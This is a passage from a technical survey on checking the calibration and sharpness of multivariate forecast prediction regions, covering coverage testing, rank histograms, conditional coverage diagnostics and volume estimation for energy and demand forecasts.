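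where n is the number of usable past scores, q is the number of inputs used to find similar cases, and ζ, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the scores change with those inputs. L is the number of observations used to fit each forecast, M the number used to scale the errors, and H the number of steps.

The first term comes from looking for similar cases. In the smoothest case it shrinks as n^(−1/3) with one input and as n^(−1/4) with two, so the n needed to make it small grows quickly as inputs are added. The second term comes from overlap and is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of non-overlapping score windows. With 5,000 scores, a 24-step forecast and L and M both equal to 100, there are only about 20 such windows.

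Because the constant is unknown, the formula cannot guarantee that a 90% region has, say, at least 88% coverage. But it does show that if the horizon and both windows double, the record must also double to keep the second term the same. The study proves that no calibration method can improve on this rate for every score that spans the same number of observations, though some individual scores are easier to calibrate. The bound also applies within a group of similar cases if it is divided by the group's probability, so it is 20 times looser for a group that contains 5% of cases.

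The study compares TRACK-J with a Bonferroni-corrected conformal box on the last 2,000 hourly forecasts from the Texas wind farm and from a bicycle-sharing system in Washington. The widths are per-step averages calculated from the volume.

| Forecast, 90% level | TRACK-J: coverage | Box: coverage | TRACK-J: width | Box: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, 3 hours | 90.0% | 96.5% | 127 MWh | 152 MWh |
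| Wind, 10 hours | 90.4% | 97.8% | 205 MWh | 235 MWh |
| Bicycles, 3 hours | 90.2% | 92.3% | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| Bicycles, 10 hours | 89.5% | 90.8% | 3.93 | 3.99 |

TRACK-J's coverage was closer to 90% in all four tests. It also varied less between situations, which is better evidence for weighting similar cases than TRACK-J's smaller width. The widths are hard to compare because the Bonferroni correction makes the box too large and the two regions have different shapes. For three-hour bicycle forecasts, TRACK-J's coverage ranged from 89% to 92% across four groups of inputs, compared with 86% to 100% for the box. Its coverage was less even for ten-hour wind forecasts, falling to 84% in one group.

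Weighting can go wrong when few past cases resemble the present one, because a single extreme score may then set the threshold. In a simulation with changing volatility and three steps, TRACK-J's median width was 32, but a few very large regions raised its mean width to 113, compared with 39 for the box. The theory also does not cover lasting changes in the errors, such as those that follow a new weather model. After such a change, the forecaster still needs an adaptive level or a threshold based on recent scores.

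## Measuring calibration of a joint region

The guarantees in the previous section rest on assumptions that real forecasts rarely meet exactly, so a forecaster still has to check the finished region against new outcomes. The basic check has four steps:

1. Set aside test days that had no influence on the forecasting model, the region's shape, its threshold or the choice between methods.
2. For each test day and each nominal level, such as 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, record whether the region contains the whole outcome. If it does not, the day is a miss.
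3. For each level, compute the share of days without a miss. This is the observed joint coverage.
4. Plot the observed coverage against the nominal level.

Forecasters call this plot a reliability diagram. The points for calibrated regions lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the regions are too large, and points below it mean they are too small.

If a day's 3 pm measurement is missing and another hour lies outside the region, the day is certainly a miss. If all the other hours lie inside, the day could be a hit or a miss. Dropping only these undecided days removes likely hits and lowers the observed coverage, so it is better to drop every day with a missing measurement.

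The table shows three common patterns, calculated for elliptical regions and two normally distributed quantities. In the last column, the true variance is a quarter of the forecast variance on half the days and 1.75 times it on the other half, so the forecast variance is right on average.

| Nominal level | True variance twice the forecast | True variance half the forecast | True variance changes daily |
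|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 68% | 99% | 87% |
| 95% | 78% | 99.8% | 91% |

The values in the last column are too high at low levels and too low at high ones, the same pattern as in the ellipsoids with chi-squared thresholds. Errors with heavier tails than the forecast distribution also produce this pattern, and forecasts with heavier tails than the real errors produce the opposite pattern. A forecaster who tested only the 90% level would find a gap of 3 points and could easily miss the problem.

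### How much coverage varies by chance

The standard error of observed coverage is √(q(1−q)/n), the same formula as for the share of scenarios inside a region, except that n is now the number of independent test days. For 245 test days, as in the solar study, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points at the 95% level and 3.2 points at the 50% level. A perfectly calibrated 95% region would usually miss on 6 to 19 of those days, giving an observed coverage between 92% and 98%.

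The points on a reliability diagram all come from the same days. A few bad weeks can lower the whole curve, so 19 points below the diagonal are not independent evidence of miscalibration. Averaging the absolute deviations over the 19 levels does not remove the noise. With 245 independent days, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The solar study's deviations of 6.3 and 7.6 percentage points are well above that, so both sets of boxes were clearly miscalibrated.

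The difference in coverage between two methods depends only on the days when one region contains the outcome and the other does not. Suppose that over 245 days, region A alone contains the outcome on 13 days and region B alone on 7. A's coverage is then 2.4 points higher, with a standard error of about √20/245, or 1.8 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.7 points for 90% regions, because it ignores that the two regions tend to contain or miss the outcome on the same days.

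Conformal calibration adds another source of error. When a 90% region is calibrated on 99 past days, its true coverage has a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and testing it on 245 days adds a sampling error of 1.9 points. The combined standard deviation is 3.6 points, so an observed coverage of 86% is consistent with the guarantee.

### Overlapping forecasts and clustered misses

All these figures assume that misses on different days are independent. If misses cluster, the standard error over a long record grows by a factor of

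√(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

where ρₖ is the correlation between misses k forecasts apart. If ρ₁ is 0.3 and each later correlation is 0.3 times the one before, the factor is 1.36. The standard error at the 50% level in the solar example would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 points.

Overlapping windows have a much larger effect. If a forecaster issues a 24-hour forecast every hour, one extreme hour appears in 24 successive windows and can cause 24 misses. If the correlation between misses falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 24 forecasts, the standard error grows by a factor of √24, or 4.9. For 1,000 forecasts at the 90% level, it is then 4.6 percentage points instead of 0.9.

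Dividing the record into blocks gives a more honest standard error without a model of the dependence:

1. Keep the hits and misses in time order and cut the record into B consecutive blocks, each several times as long as the forecast window.
2. Compute the coverage in each block.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the block coverages by √B.

For example, 240 days make 12 blocks of 20 days. If the block coverages have a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 points under independence at the 90% level. A block bootstrap extends this to the whole reliability diagram. It draws blocks at random with replacement until they add up to the original length, recomputes the curve, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Each block should include the results for every level and method, so that comparisons between methods stay paired. Both estimates are rough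 when there are only a dozen blocks.

*Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) instead uses HAC standard errors, which estimate the correlations between nearby forecasts and include them in the variance.

*Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) finds that for a reliable ensemble, the ranks of successive outcomes cannot stay correlated for longer than the lead time, which makes the lead time a useful guide to the block length. When a forecast is issued, the forecaster already knows the outcomes of all windows that have ended. If a new 90% region has a 90% chance of containing the outcome given everything known at that moment, misses in those windows cannot make another miss more likely. Misses that cluster beyond the lead time are therefore evidence of miscalibration, even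 if the overall coverage is exactly 90%.

### The smallest region that contains the outcome

Counting hits at a few fixed levels discards some information. If the regions are nested, so that each contains all the regions at lower levels, every outcome has a containing level, which is the lowest nominal level whose region contains it. The 70% region contains an outcome exactly when the outcome's containing level is at most 70%. If the regions are calibrated at every level, 70% of containing levels are therefore at most 70%. The same holds for every other percentage, so the containing levels are uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%.

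When a region's threshold is set from scenarios, the containing level is the share of scenarios that score no higher than the outcome. If 730 of 1,000 scenarios score no higher, the containing level is 73%. For a conformal region, the forecaster instead ranks the outcome's score among the past scores. Boxes optimised separately for each level may not be nested, in which case the forecaster can check calibration only by counting how many outcomes fall inside the boxes at each level.

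A histogram of containing levels has the same information as a finely spaced reliability diagram, but shows more directly where the problem is. Too many high values mean the regions are too small, and too many low values mean they are too large. A U-shape corresponds to the last column of the table above. Knüppel and colleagues illustrate the first case with 1,000 outcomes whose variance is twice the forecast variance. Their histogram has a large peak above 0.9, as expected, because about 32% of outcomes should fall outside the 90% region.

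One recommendation is to use a proper scoring rule as the nonconformity score. If the model supplies a density, the logarithmic score (minus the log of the density at the outcome) gives the level of the smallest highest density region that contains the outcome. If the model supplies only scenarios, the energy score is used instead. The outcome's average distance from one set of scenarios is compared with the average distance from that set of each scenario in a separate set.

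With the logarithmic score, the containing level is 1 minus the older Box density ordinate transform, which is named after the statistician George Box, not after box-shaped regions. For a normal forecast, the transform is the probability that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds the outcome's squared Mahalanobis distance D².

This formula fails if the mean and covariance come from a small ensemble. Baran and Leutbecher (2025), in *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law*, simulated calibrated forecasts of 30 quantities with 50 scenarios each. Almost every outcome landed in the histogram's most extreme bin, as if the forecasts had been far too narrow. They correct this by comparing

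n(n−d)D² / (d(n²−1))

with an F distribution with d and n−d degrees of freedom, where n is the number of scenarios. For 24 quantities and 50 scenarios, this raises the 90% threshold on D² from 33 to about 78. The corrected histogram was flat for calibrated forecasts, even with 30 quantities, but the correction requires normal scenarios and more scenarios than quantities.

Their simulations also show that a single histogram may not identify what is wrong with a forecast. Too little variance and too much correlation skewed the histogram in the same direction, because both make the ellipsoid too small.

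### Rank histograms for whole scenarios

Weather forecasters usually use ranks for the same problem. A multivariate rank histogram uses a "pre-rank", a function that reduces the outcome and each scenario to a single number. The forecaster ranks the outcome's number among the scenarios' numbers and repeats this for many forecasts. If the outcome is statistically indistinguishable from the scenarios, every rank is equally likely. A nonconformity score can serve as a pre-rank, and the rank then gives the containing level.

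The earliest direct extension of the ordinary rank counts how many curves lie at or below a given curve at every time. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) shows that this works poorly in many dimensions. With 15 quantities and 19 scenarios, the histogram was close to flat even though the scenarios' standard deviation was half the true value. Curves that cross are not comparable under this rule, so most of them tie, and breaking the ties at random flattens the histogram. *Copula Calibration* (2013) extends the rank to forecasts that supply a full distribution function. According to Knüppel and colleagues, tests based on this version lose power as the dimension grows, because few draws lie below the outcome in every component.

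Thorarinsdottir and colleagues propose two alternatives. The average rank is the mean of the curve's ranks over all times. Band depth measures how central the curve is, by averaging

(m − rₖ)(rₖ − 1)

over all times k, where rₖ is the curve's rank at time k among m curves, including the outcome. With five curves, a middle rank of 3 contributes 4, while the lowest and highest ranks contribute 0. A low band-depth rank therefore means an outlying outcome. Both measures detected the same underdispersed scenarios clearly, and the evidence from band depth seemed to become stronger in higher dimensions.

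An older method uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects a set of points. The method compares the tree's length without the outcome to its length without each scenario in turn. Wilks (2004), in *The minimum spanning tree (MST) histogram as a verification tool*, notes that the raw version cannot distinguish a biased ensemble from an underdispersed one.

### When one histogram is flat and another is not

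A flat histogram shows only that the forecast is calibrated for that pre-rank. In one simulation by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, the forecast for 15 successive values gave each value the correct standard normal distribution but had the wrong correlations between times. The forecast correlation decayed steadily with the time between values, while the true correlation went up and down as it decayed. The average-rank histogram, from 10,000 forecasts with 19 scenarios each, was still flat, but the error was visible in the band-depth histogram and very clear in the spanning-tree histogram.

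The average rank hardly changes because it depends mainly on whether the curve as a whole is high or low, and the forecast's correlation errors barely affect how much that overall level varies. The correlation between values two steps apart is 0.51 under the forecast but 0.32 in truth, and the correlation between values four steps apart is 0.26 under the forecast but 0.41 in truth. Across all pairs, these errors almost cancel, so the variance of the sum of the 15 values is 73.1 under the forecast and 73.6 in truth.

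In another simulation, the true correlations lasted much longer than the forecast ones. This time the average-rank histogram showed the miscalibration most clearly, and the spanning-tree histogram was almost flat. Neither method is better in general, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise looking at several multivariate histograms as well as the marginal ones.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* argues for simpler pre-ranks that each test one property. The mean of the d values tests location, and their variance around that mean tests scale. For dependence, it uses

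−γ(h) / s²

where γ(h) is half the average squared difference between values h steps apart and s² is the variance of the values. In simulations with ten quantities and 20 scenarios, each of the three clearly revealed the kind of error it was meant for. The separation is not perfect, because the scale pre-rank also reacts to wrong correlations. Average ranks did not react to variance errors of 15% to 25%, although they had clearly shown the much larger errors in the earlier study.

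The first pre-rank to try for a prediction region is the region's own score, because a flat histogram then means the region itself has the right coverage. Other pre-ranks help explain why coverage is wrong, and may reveal faults in the scenarios that make the region larger than necessary.

### Coverage in different situations

A region can have 90% coverage overall and still cover too rarely on stormy days. The simplest check is to divide the test days into groups and compute coverage in each. Natural ways to group them are by season, forecast wind speed, or the size of the region. If the largest third of regions cover too often and the smallest third too rarely, the forecast exaggerates the differences between certain and uncertain days.

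Small groups make these comparisons noisy. If 245 days are split into four equal groups, coverage at the 90% level has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points in each group. Even if the true coverage were 90% in every group, the observed coverage would differ from 90% by about 3 points on average. A forecaster should choose a few groups in advance and compare the observed gaps with the gap expected by chance.

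The same applies to rolling windows, such as the 30-forecast runs in the tests of SPACE. A calibrated 90% region with independent misses has a 2.6% chance of missing seven or more times in a given window of 30, which means coverage of 77% or less. Over 12 separate windows, the chance of this happening at least once is 27%, and higher if the forecaster looks at every overlapping window. Knüppel and colleagues suggest a related plot that uses more information than hits and misses. For each date, it shows the outcome's score minus the average score expected under that day's forecast, so a long run of positive values indicates a period when the forecaster was overconfident.

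For continuous monitoring, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* recommends e-values, which let a forecaster check the evidence after every outcome without raising the risk of a false alarm. The paper applies them to ranks, but misses give a simpler example. To test a 90% region against a miss rate of 20%, the forecaster starts at 1 and multiplies by 2 after each miss and by 8/9 after each hit. If the region is calibrated and the forecasts do not overlap, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true miss rate is 20%, the product typically reaches 20 after about 70 forecasts.

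Other methods search for the situations in which coverage is worst. Worst-slab coverage treats the inputs of each forecast, such as temperature and wind speed, as a point in space. It computes coverage in many slabs, each lying between two parallel planes and containing at least a set share of the cases, and reports the lowest value. Because this is the lowest of many noisy values, it is biased low even when the true coverage is correct in every slab. Choosing the slab on one half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other half removes this bias.

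In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) test whether coverage holds in every situation by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether the region will contain the outcome. If coverage is always 90%, no classifier can do better than predicting a 90% chance every time. They call the improvement over this constant prediction the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

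Their preferred version, L₁-ERT, estimates the average absolute gap between actual and nominal coverage. At the 90% level, it works as follows:

1. Split the test cases into five parts. For each part, train the classifier on the other four.
2. Where the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, add 0.1 for a hit and subtract 0.9 for a miss.
3. Where it predicts coverage below 90%, add 0.9 for a miss and subtract 0.1 for a hit.
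4. Divide the total by the number of cases.

This version is easier to estimate than those that need exact probabilities, because the classifier only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below 90%. Wrong predictions lower the result on average, so the estimate is conservative. With forecasts over time, the five parts should be long consecutive blocks. Otherwise the classifier can learn from neighbouring forecasts that overlap with the ones it is tested on.

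Braun and colleagues tested the diagnostics on a single simulated quantity with eight inputs, only one of which affects the spread of the outcome. One set of 90% intervals had the same width everywhere and so covered too much in some situations and too little in others. The other used the true quantiles and had exactly 90% coverage in every situation. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Diagnostic | Constant width | True quantiles | Separates the two? |
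|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between groups of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | No |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% | No |
| L₁-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | Yes |

The true average gap for the constant-width intervals was 9.8 points. Grouping by automatic clustering on eight inputs failed because the clusters mixed cases with large and small spread. Grouping by region size also failed because all the constant-width intervals are the same size. Worst-slab coverage indicated a problem for both the constant-width intervals and the true quantiles, and still did so for the true quantiles with 50,000 cases.

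The measured L₁-ERT also depends on the classifier. Across eight real datasets, the value obtained with gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) averaged 69% of the largest value obtained with any method, compared with 34% for grouping. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is also fast.

The evidence for ERT is strong, but 1,500 cases is more than four years of daily forecasts. With one year of data, a forecaster who already suspects that coverage depends on wind speed will probably learn more by checking coverage in two or three wind-speed groups than by training a classifier with many inputs.

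### Averaging the coverage of separate intervals

Some studies of multivariate forecasts do not measure joint coverage. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) train neural networks to simulate the motion of physical systems. They compute the coverage of a marginal interval for each variable at each step, then average over variables, steps and starting points.

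Some researchers argue that joint coverage is hard to compare with the nominal level, because the joint coverage of calibrated marginal intervals usually falls as variables are added. The average coverage of the individual intervals stays at the nominal level however many variables there are, so it can be used to compare systems of different sizes. It also tends to have less sampling error, because each forecast supplies many values.

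This is a sensible way to check marginal intervals, as Brunzema and colleagues do. Their objection applies to a box made of marginal intervals but not to a region built for joint coverage, because that region's observed joint coverage can be compared directly with the nominal level for any d.

Averaged marginal coverage, like any check of separate intervals, cannot detect wrong dependence. It can also miss errors in the marginals. If 90% intervals cover 100% of outcomes for 12 of the 24 hours and 80% for the other 12, the average coverage is still 90%.

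*Probabilistic Forecasting of Temporal Trajectories of Regional Power Production* (Thorarinsdottir, Løland and Lenkoski, 2019) compared three models of Germany's hourly wind power output, two of which treated the errors in different hours as independent. The average coverage of the 80% marginal intervals was between 77% and 81% for all three models on each of the three days ahead. But the band-depth histograms for the first 24 hours showed that the two models with independent errors were badly miscalibrated.

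Adding a Gaussian copula brought all three models to roughly the same joint calibration. For the better of the two models with independent errors, it also improved the CRPS for the highest output over 72 hours from 1,679 to 935 MW. Someone who looked only at the average coverage of the hourly intervals would have seen no reason to add the copula.

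## Measuring sharpness by volume

If two regions both contain the outcome as often as stated, the smaller one is sharper. The usual measure of size is volume, which means length for one quantity, area for two, and so on.

### Formulas for boxes, ellipsoids and polyhedra

The volume of a box is the product of its widths. If the limits for quantity k are lₖ and hₖ,

V = (h₁ − l₁) × (h₂ − l₂) × … × (h_d − l_d)

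The ellipsoid (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) ≤ c has volume

V = π^(d/2) / (d/2)! × c^(d/2) × √det Σ

For odd d, the gamma function Γ(d/2 + 1) replaces the factorial. Correlation lowers the determinant det Σ, and with it the volume.

Braun and colleagues calculate the volume of a norm ball ‖M(y − μ)‖ ≤ 1 by dividing the volume of the norm's unit ball by det M. For the polyhedra in an earlier section, with threshold c, this gives volumes of (2c)^d/d! × √det Σ for P¹ and (2c)^d × √det Σ for P^∞.

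### Estimating the volume of other shapes

Most regions that take their shape from the scenarios have no volume formula. In two dimensions, Bieshaar and colleagues trace the boundary as a polygon and use the surveyor's area formula. In more dimensions, the standard method is Monte Carlo estimation:

1. Find a box that encloses the region.
2. Draw N points uniformly at random in the box.
3. Count the points that fall inside the region.
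4. Multiply the box's volume by the share of points inside.

If the true share is p, the estimate has a relative standard error of √((1−p)/(pN)). In high dimensions p becomes tiny, so this error is large unless N is very large. The table shows this for an ellipsoid in the smallest box that encloses it. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring quantities, 0.9² between quantities two apart, and so on.

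| Quantities | Share inside, independent | Points needed for a 5% standard error | Share inside, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 110 | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 2,000 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 160,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| 24 | 1 in 8.7 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

With 24 quantities, a million random points will almost certainly all miss the ellipsoid, and the estimated volume will be zero.

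For their tests on real data, Meyer and Xu drew the points from an enlarged ellipsoid instead of a box. The ellipsoid fits the region more closely, which removes most of the loss due to correlation. Enlarging it makes more points miss the region, because an ellipsoid 20% longer in every direction has about 6 times the volume in 10 dimensions and about 80 times in 24. But if the enclosure is too small, the estimate leaves out any part of the region outside it. Meyer and Xu also used the same random points for every method in a given run, so that chance differences between sets of points did not affect the comparison.

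### Using the scenarios as sample points

Importance sampling draws points where the region is likely to be and corrects for drawing them unevenly. Scenarios are natural sample points if the model supplies their density f. With m scenarios x₁, …, x_m, the estimate is

V ≈ (1/m) × the sum of 1/f(xₛ) over the scenarios inside the region

Scenarios count for more where they are rare, because each one represents a larger volume there. The scenarios must be new draws, not the ones used to build the region. On average, the estimate equals the true volume. Dheur and colleagues estimate region sizes this way.

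This method can require far fewer points than uniform sampling. For the 90% ellipsoid around 24 independent standard normal quantities, it needs about 2,600 scenarios to estimate the volume with a standard error of 5%, while uniform sampling needs 3.5 trillion points. But the method works only if scenarios reach most of the region's volume. For the 90% box around the same quantities, it would need more than 10¹⁶ scenarios to do as well, because most of the box's volume is near its corners, where several quantities are extreme at once and scenarios almost never fall. The box's volume has an exact formula, but other regions with large, nearly empty parts may not have one. One warning sign is an estimate that depends mostly on a few scenarios with very low density.

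When a region is a union of equal balls around scenarios, adding up the volumes of the balls counts any overlap more than once. Instead, we can pick a ball at random, draw a point uniformly inside it and count how many balls contain that point. Repeating this many times, we estimate the union's volume as the total volume of the balls multiplied by the average of 1/count. This method needs no density, and it works in high dimension because every point lands inside the region.

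### Counting only feasible outcomes

The part of a region below zero output or above full capacity should not count towards its volume. For a box, we cut off each interval at these physical limits before multiplying the widths. For other shapes, a Monte Carlo estimate counts only the points that are both inside the region and within these limits.

The correction can be large. If the errors are independent and the ellipsoid is centred at zero output in all 24 hours, only 1/2²⁴ of its volume, about one part in 17 million, lies above zero in every hour. Comparing volumes is therefore meaningless if one method's regions are cut off and another's are not.

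Golestaneh and colleagues improve the Monte Carlo estimate for ellipsoids by using the smallest box that encloses the ellipsoid, which runs from μₖ − √(cΣₖₖ) to μₖ + √(cΣₖₖ) for quantity k. An earlier study had used a cube with sides as long as the ellipsoid's longest axis. For two standard normal quantities with a correlation of 0.9, the cube (here a square) has 1.9 times the area of the smallest box. For 24 hours with the correlations in the table above, the cube has about ten trillion times the volume.

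To check convergence, they added 1% more points and recorded how much the estimated volume changed.

| Random points | Tighter box | Cube, earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | | 0.952% |
| 5,000 | 0.614% | |
| 10,000 | 0.550% | |
| 20,000 | 0.297% | 0.322% |
| 50,000 | 0.207% | |
| 100,000 | 0.095% | |
| 500,000 | | 0.116% |

These percentages make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Adding 1% more points typically changes an estimate by only about a tenth of its standard error, so a change of 0.095% suggests a standard error of around 1%. The two columns also come from different ellipsoids, so comparing them is weak evidence that the tighter box is better, although this follows from the geometry. Golestaneh and colleagues do not state the dimension used in this test, and the results do not show that the estimates would be accurate for 24 hours. If every point misses the region,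 adding 1% more points will probably not change the estimate.

### Why raw volume misleads

Small differences in width per dimension compound into large differences in volume. For 24 independent standard normal quantities, the 90% box has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ and the 90% ellipsoid about 3.5 × 10¹⁵, so the box is about 400 times as large. A cube with the box's volume has sides of 5.70, and a cube with the ellipsoid's volume has sides of 4.44. The box is therefore only 1.28 times as large per dimension, and 1.28²⁴ is about 400.

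The same effect explains why the two copulas in the solar study differed by 12% in average volume but only about 1% in width per hour. The volumes themselves are just as hard to interpret, because a small volume can belong to a wide box. The Gaussian copula's 95% boxes had an average volume of 0.0049 in units of the farm's capacity. The eleventh root of 0.0049 is 0.62, so a box of that volume spans about 62% of the farm's capacity in a typical hour.

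The simplest remedy is to report the d-th root of the volume, V^(1/d), which for a box is the geometric mean of its widths. This allows comparisons between forecasts with different numbers of hours. Zhang and colleagues report the root for their real datasets, and Golestaneh and colleagues use it in their score for ellipsoids.

Using the logarithm of the volume avoids numbers too large or small for a computer. For a box, it is the sum of the logarithms of the widths. Dheur and colleagues needed it for images with 3,072 values, because the average volume exceeded the largest number the computer could represent. The median log volume was about −7,100 for boxes and −8,330 for highest density regions, a difference of 1,230, or 0.40 per value. If these are natural logarithms, the boxes had about 10⁵³⁴ times the volume of the highest density regions, which were about a third narrower per value.

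Weather forecasters have long taken the root. *Multivariate probabilistic forecasting using Bayesian model averaging and copulas* (2012) uses a measure called determinant sharpness:

(det Σ)^(1/(2d))

For an ellipsoid, V^(1/d) is determinant sharpness multiplied by √c and a constant that depends only on d. Determinant sharpness therefore describes the forecast's spread before anyone sets a threshold. A forecast with overconfident scenarios scores well on it, even if calibration later makes the region large. Determinant sharpness is also sensitive to outliers, according to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), which compares it with a new measure on forecasts of two wind components at four locations. The two measures agreed closely at 24 hours ahead but less well at 120 hours.

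A small ensemble also looks sharper than it should. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) gives the expected log determinant of a covariance matrix estimated from normal scenarios. For 24 quantities and 50 scenarios, the formula implies that determinant sharpness is typically 14% too low, and that an ellipsoid with a fixed threshold has 2.3% of the volume it should have. With 500 scenarios, determinant sharpness is 1.3% too low. Comparing ensembles of different sizes without correcting for this bias favours the smaller one.

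### Averaging over days

The average volume over a test period can depend almost entirely on a few uncertain days. Suppose a 24-hour box has a width of 1 in every hour on 90% of days and a width of 2 on the other 10%. Its volume is 1 on most days and 16.8 million on the others. The possible summaries differ widely:

| Summary | Width per hour |
|---|---|
| d-th root of the average volume | 1.82 |
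| Average of the daily d-th roots | 1.10 |
| Median of the daily d-th roots | 1.00 |

It is therefore better to take the root for each day before averaging. Dheur and colleagues report the median size as well as the mean because a few very uncertain cases can dominate the mean. But the median doesn't reflect extremely large regions if they occur on fewer than half of the days. Reporting the mean and median of the daily roots, along with a high percentile such as the 95th, shows both the typical size and how large the regions get on bad days.

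Some adaptive methods occasionally issue a region that includes every outcome. One such region makes the average volume infinite, unless physical limits bound the possible outcomes.

### Units and scaling

Changing from megawatts to kilowatts multiplies the volume of a 24-hour region by 10⁷² for every method, so the methods' volume ratios and ranking stay the same. This also holds when one quantity is in megawatts and another in degrees, whereas a ranking by total width can then change with the choice of units. Comparing volumes across wind farms or averaging them over datasets still requires a common scale. Dividing the values by capacity or by their long-run standard deviation is usually enough.

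Units can also affect an ellipsoid's shape when the method discards directions whose variance falls below a tolerance. Li and colleagues standardise their scenarios before computing the covariance matrix, but convert the matrix back to the original units before discarding directions. The method could therefore drop a variable just because its units give it small numerical values. Applying the tolerance to the correlation matrix would avoid this.

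### When the volume is close to zero

One very narrow interval can make a whole box look sharp. If a box has a width of 0.5 in 23 hours and 0.001 in an hour just before sunrise, its V^(1/24) is 0.39 instead of 0.5. The forecast looks 23% sharper because of one hour whose output was never in doubt. If any width is zero, the volume is zero too, however wide the other intervals are. The best solution is to leave such hours out for every method, as Golestaneh and Gooi did by forecasting only from 7 am to 5 pm.

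Ellipsoids have a related problem when the covariance matrix has no inverse. The ellipsoid is then undefined, but the volume formula gives zero. *Conformal prediction for multi-dimensional time series by ellipsoidal sets* (Xu, Jiang and Xie, 2024), which introduced MultiDimSPCI, leaves out the directions with almost no variance, as SPACE does. The region is then unbounded in those directions, so its volume is infinite. Multiplying only the retained variances gives a finite number, but this is a volume in fewer dimensions and cannot be compared with a d-dimensional one.

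Setting a minimum variance gives the ellipsoid a nonzero volume, but that volume depends on the minimum. In the earlier example of 50 scenarios for 72 quantities, raising the minimum from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the 23 directions without variance multiplies the volume by 10²³ and the width per dimension by 2.1 if the threshold stays the same. Recalibrating the threshold offsets some of this increase. A forecaster who reports such a volume should state the minimum and show the volume for at least one other minimum.

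Sometimes a direction is missing because the quantities have an exact relation, and more scenarios will not help. Meyer and Xu dropped the above-ground floor area from their house-sale data because it always equals the total area minus the basement area.

### Sizes that matter to the user

Volume treats all dimensions alike. If a 24-hour box becomes twice as wide at 6 pm and 3% narrower in each of the other 23 hours, its volume stays about the same, but the box is less useful to an operator whose main concern is the evening peak.

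Volume also gives equal weight to space near the centre of the region and space near its edge. Xu and colleagues allow their method to cut a smaller ellipsoid out of the middle of the region if this reduces the volume for the same estimated coverage. The region then excludes outcomes close to the forecast, which few users would want. The possible saving is also small when there are many dimensions. For 24 normal quantities, the 5% ellipsoid has only about 0.003% of the volume of the 90% one.

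The mean width is the average distance between the upper and lower limits over the hours. It is easy to explain and doesn't fall close to zero just because one hour's width does. It can also reverse a ranking by volume. For 24 independent hours, the 90% ellipsoid has a smaller volume than the box, but its limits are about twice as far apart in each hour. Mean width is the natural measure for someone who will read hourly limits off a chart, but volume is better for someone who will use the ellipsoid's full shape.

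If the decision depends on a particular combination of the quantities, the best measure is the region's extent in that direction. For a weighted sum aᵀy, such as the daily total, a box's extent is the sum of |aₖ| times the width in hour k, and an ellipsoid's follows from the worst-case formula given earlier. Golestaneh and colleagues also give the point at which the ellipsoid reaches its highest value:

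y = μ + √(c / aᵀΣa) × Σa

The point with the highest noon value in a prediction region gives an operator a complete worst-case day to inspect. If the forecast errors at noon and 1 pm are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the highest noon value in the 90% ellipse is 2.15 standard deviations above its forecast, and the 1 pm value at that point is 1.93 above its own.

The quantile surfaces of Bieshaar and colleagues provide the distance from the centre to the boundary along an axis, which is different from the extent. In this example, the distance along the noon axis is 0.94, because the 1 pm value stays at its forecast. Using this distance as the limit for noon would understate the risk by more than half.

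The user can also measure a region's size by the cost of the resulting decision. For each test day, the user solves the planning problem with each region and records the worst-case planned cost. The region with the smaller volume can lead to a higher cost, as the ellipse does for an operator who buys reserve in proportion to the largest possible shortfall in a two-hour total.

Zhang and colleagues propose a version that adds up losses over the whole region instead of taking the worst one. If ℓ(z, y) is the loss from decision z when the outcome is y, the measure is the integral of ℓ(z, y) over the region, using the decision that makes it smallest. If the loss is 1 everywhere, the measure is the volume. With other losses, parts of the region where outcomes do little harm, such as surplus output that the operator can easily switch off, add little to the total. But the integral gives every outcome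 in the region equal weight, regardless of its probability, so it is not the operator's expected cost.

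## Judging coverage and volume together

Choosing between two methods is easy when one method's region is smaller and its coverage is more accurate. More often, the smaller region also misses more outcomes, and a single number for weighing the reduction in volume against the loss of coverage would be convenient.

### The interval score and its limits

For a single quantity, such a number exists. If an interval runs from l to h at nominal level 1−α and the outcome is y, its interval score is

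IS = (h − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

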